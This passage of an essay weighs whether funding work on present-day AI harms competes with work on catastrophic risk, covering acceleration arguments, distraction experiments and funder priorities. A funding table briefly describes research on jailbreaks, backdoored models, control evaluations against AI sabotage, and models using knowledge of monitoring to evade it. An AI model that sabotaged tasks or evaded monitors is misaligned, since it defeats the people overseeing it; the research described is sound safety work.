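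Someone could also reject the first premise and hope that safety will improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this for three reasons. Safety measures depend on fallible people and equipment. Keeping a very powerful system safe requires near-perfect control, while doing damage requires very little. And even if safety keeps up with danger on average, it will sometimes fall behind. These are good reasons to expect accidents, but they don't make a disaster certain, and Cappelen and colleagues leave open that people may choose not to build extremely powerful AI.

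A third reply is that people can limit the damage when AI fails. A company that restricts what its agents can delete makes their failures less serious, which weakens the second premise. Cappelen and his co-authors say they do not object to ordinary measures of this kind unless these encourage faster development, but they worry that such measures could make the timing of failures less predictable. If damage grows with the square of time, a failure certain to happen in year 5 does 25 units of damage, while one equally likely in year 2 or year 8 does 34 on average.

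Most work on present harms would count as ordinary mitigation on their terms. For a funder considering that work, the only part of their objection that still applies is that the work might speed up AI.

### Safer products arrive sooner

People have been slow to adopt AI in medicine and other areas where mistakes can do serious harm. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes a lag of decades between innovation and use, and gives safety as a major reason. One tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, seemed accurate when its maker tested it but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. If research could prevent failures like that, hospitals would have less reason to wait.

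The same is true of agents. Rabanser and colleagues note that programmers widely adopted AI coding assistants despite their mistakes, because a person checks the output. They say an agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant but shouldn't work alone. So making such an agent more consistent would reduce its errors, and it could also lead a company to stop checking its work.

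Critch has since put the concern more strongly, arguing in *Safety isn't safety without a social model* (2024) that advances in safety and alignment almost always bring powerful AI closer, because companies use them to release products sooner. *Want to win the AGI race?* presents much the same connection as an advantage. It argues that the public is likely to obstruct powerful AI unless developers have a convincing way to control it, so a company that wants to get ahead should find one.

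A small speed-up could outweigh the benefits of a fix. Suppose each of the 450 people in the example would otherwise have lost 40 years of life, so the fix saves 18,000 years. If there is a 5% chance that AI kills 8 billion people, bringing that event forward by a year loses 400 million years of life on average, so bringing it forward by 24 minutes would lose about as many years as the fix saves.

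The same arithmetic applies to AI's benefits. If AI were going to produce treatments that save 10 million lives a year, getting them 24 minutes earlier would save about 450 more people. Whether a speed-up is bad overall therefore depends on what a funder expects from AI in general. Critch doesn't think faster is always more dangerous, because if AI arrives later, developers may have built up so much computing power that its abilities jump suddenly.

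A single grant is also unlikely to speed up AI by much. An industry that spends $500 billion a year on AI spends $2 million in about two minutes. To bring powerful AI forward by 24 minutes, a $2 million reliability grant would have to speed up progress more than ten times as effectively as the industry's average dollar. That is possible, since a published method can spread to every company, but it is a strong assumption.

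If companies would have done the work just as soon without a reliability grant, the grant neither prevents harm nor speeds up AI. Critics who say the grant will speed up AI are therefore accepting that it changes what companies can do.

Some reliability work could delay product releases. Rabanser and his co-authors suggest that organisations should require a minimum level of consistency and safety before an agent leaves a restricted trial, much as airliners must be certified before entering service. They also recognise that companies may use good scores to justify releasing an agent too early. A test that reveals a problem seems less likely to speed up AI development than a technique that fixes one, though a company that learns of a problem will usually try to fix it.

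### Does fear of extinction distract from present harms?

Even if research on one problem doesn't make the other worse, the two could compete for attention and money. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of this claim in three online experiments between February and June 2024. Of the 10,800 participants, 1,500 were British and the rest were American.

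The researchers divided participants into four groups. One read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the harm was and how much it would matter.

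The table shows how the headlines about existential threats changed people's ratings. An asterisk marks results that stayed significant at the 5% level after the researchers corrected for testing 69 preregistered hypotheses. Without that correction, about three of the 69 would pass the test by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

| What participants rated | Scale | First experiment | Second | Third |
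|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28* | not asked | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18* | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Reading about extinction made people take extinction more seriously without consistently making them less worried about immediate harm. The only sign of distraction was the 0.42-point fall in the second experiment, which narrowly missed significance after the correction and didn't reappear in the larger third experiment. Participants in all the groups still saw immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

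The experiments measured opinions just after people had read a few headlines. They can't show what happens after years of news coverage, or how a foundation's board divides its money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people treat AI as human, similarly says that the findings are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

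Events after the spring of 2023, when warnings about extinction filled the news, provide some evidence about institutions:

- **Policy.** President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as larger dangers. Britain's AI Safety Summit in November leaned the other way, with three of its four discussions of risk covering subjects related to extinction.
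- **Searches.** Google searches for AI ethics, algorithmic bias and AI copyright issues rose.
- **Followers.** Well-known critics of present-day AI, including Emily Bender and Meredith Whittaker, gained followers on Twitter faster than before.
- **Grants.** In 2021 the Ford Foundation had given the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year.
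- **Environmentalism.** Few environmentalists complain that fear of climate disaster distracts from immediate problems. But air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide and gets much less attention than climate change, so perhaps more of them should.

None of this is strong evidence. Interest in AI was growing quickly, so attention to present harms might have grown even faster without the talk of extinction. Foundations can also take more than a few months to change their priorities. But people who feared that the warnings would immediately drain money from work on present harms were wrong. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* reports that the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, one of Rabanser's co-authors, has said he was wrong about the distraction argument. He had feared distraction in campaigns and policy as well as in public opinion, and thinks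 neither fear came true.

### Do present harms distract from extinction?

All this evidence is about whether concern about extinction displaces concern about present harms. A funder worried about catastrophe also needs to know whether devoting attention and money to present harms takes them away from preventing catastrophe. The answers could easily differ, because seeing companies fix false medical advice might lead someone to conclude that AI is under control, whereas learning that AI might kill everyone gives them no reason to stop worrying about false medical advice.

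Hoes and Gilardi's data could help show whether headlines about immediate harms make people less worried about extinction, because one of their groups read only those headlines. The regressions they report estimate the effects of the extinction headlines instead. They have published their data, so a funder could get at least a partial answer very cheaply.

For now, people mostly rely on argument to answer this question. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* welcomes the experiments but claims, without measurements, that concern about present harms has hurt efforts to prevent extinction by making "safety" a toxic word in American politics. A reader's comment on the post argues that halting the development of dangerous AI would also delay many present harms, whereas clever fixes for present harms could draw away money and talent and encourage people to keep building.

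There are also reasons to expect the opposite effect. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who tested messages on 1,063 people, argue that warnings about extinction have not produced lasting public pressure to regulate AI, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. Several of the researchers work for campaigning organisations, so they have a professional interest in finding messages that work. People persuaded to worry about jobs may also support laws on jobs that do nothing about extinction.

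Some laws against present harms may help more than others with catastrophic risk. *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Tokson, Arbel and Lin, 2024) gives the example of requiring companies to have testers attack a model before release. The testers would look for toxic answers, but they would also learn how easy the model is to manipulate and how much dangerous information it contains. Legislators could later amend such a law to deal with new threats, which is easier than starting from nothing. A law that only required chatbots to carry a warning about errors would help much less with catastrophic risk.

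### Who pays for what

Krakovna (2018), in *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?*, thought that immediate and long-term safety work hardly competed for money, and described their funding as two growing pies with little overlap. Donors such as Open Philanthropy and Elon Musk funded long-term safety because they cared about it specifically, and they were unlikely to fund work that would not carry over to advanced AI. The two fields also rarely competed for staff, because they attracted different people. She thought they did compete for media attention, and she would have been happy for journalists to stop writing about superintelligence altogether. She first published the piece on her own blog, and it was republished by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on large-scale risks.

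Her description of donors still fits much of what Open Philanthropy said it would fund in 2025. The table gives the funder's reasons for supporting five of its 21 research areas, the first four of which have stars.

| Research area | What the foundation wants to fund | Its reason |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks and unintentional misalignment | Searches for inputs that make models skilfully break their developers' rules | This shows how well developers can instil rules, which matters more as agents become more capable and more common |
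| Control evaluations | Tests of whether safeguards would stop an AI system bent on sabotage | Attackers may tamper with models, or models may turn out to be misaligned |
| Backdoors | Models that researchers train to misbehave, and ways to catch them | Future systems may be misaligned, and these models test the methods for dealing with them |
| Alternatives to adversarial training | New ways to improve a model's worst behaviour | Training models on known attacks doesn't protect them well against new ones and makes them less capable |
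| Robust unlearning | Ways to make models permanently forget dangerous information | Models could help people build biological weapons, or use what they know about monitoring to evade it |

These reasons are about future or extreme dangers, but some of the work would help people now. The two aims can still require different work. For example, the fourth area's rules exclude filters and monitors around a model, because the foundation thinks attackers or the model itself might find ways past them. Yet a cheap filter could be the best option for a company trying to stop everyday abuse this year.

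Funding for work on present-day harm and on catastrophic risk overlaps more than it did in 2018, though. Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences, another philanthropic organisation, helped pay for the agent reliability study by Rabanser and colleagues. Several Princeton bodies also supported it, and OpenAI and Google provided computing credits. The acknowledgements don't include the size of each contribution or the reasons for it. But the grants show that at least one major funder of work on catastrophic risk will also pay for research on ordinary mistakes, so the two kinds of project can now compete for the same money. In March 2026, the Future of Life Institute itself announced a partnership with the state of Florida to train crisis counsellors and collect reports of harm from AI companions.

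The British government has given a different reason for concentrating on extreme risks. In 2023 it put £100 million into a taskforce on advanced models, which later became the AI Security Institute. The organisers of that year's AI Safety Summit said they did not mean to minimise bias, misinformation or job losses, but thought existing international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with them. This argument from neglectedness depends on how well those processes and governments actually deal with these problems.

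Foundations that focus on present harms mostly fund groups that investigate and campaign against harmful uses of AI. The Ford Foundation has supported the Algorithmic Justice League, as well as the Distributed AI Research Institute, where Alex Hanna works, with $1.1 million for the latter over two years from August 2023. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on current harms. A researcher with an idea for making agents more consistent might not fit these funders' programmes any better than Open Philanthropy's.

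The two kinds of work may compete more within companies, where one budget has to cover both. Lazar and Nelson (2023), in *AI safety on whose terms?*, wrote that big AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the teams that worked on harms from current products. The investment may not have caused the cuts, since a company might have cut those teams anyway to save money.

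Whether a new grant takes anything from work on catastrophic risk depends on where the money comes from. If a donor moved by Bowen Wan's death gives $1 million that would otherwise have gone to a hospital, work on catastrophic risk loses nothing. If a foundation takes the $1 million from a fixed AI safety budget, that work loses $1 million, less whatever the reliability research contributes to it. The loss can be greater than the grant itself if the grant pays for hard-to-replace researchers who would otherwise have worked on catastrophic risk.
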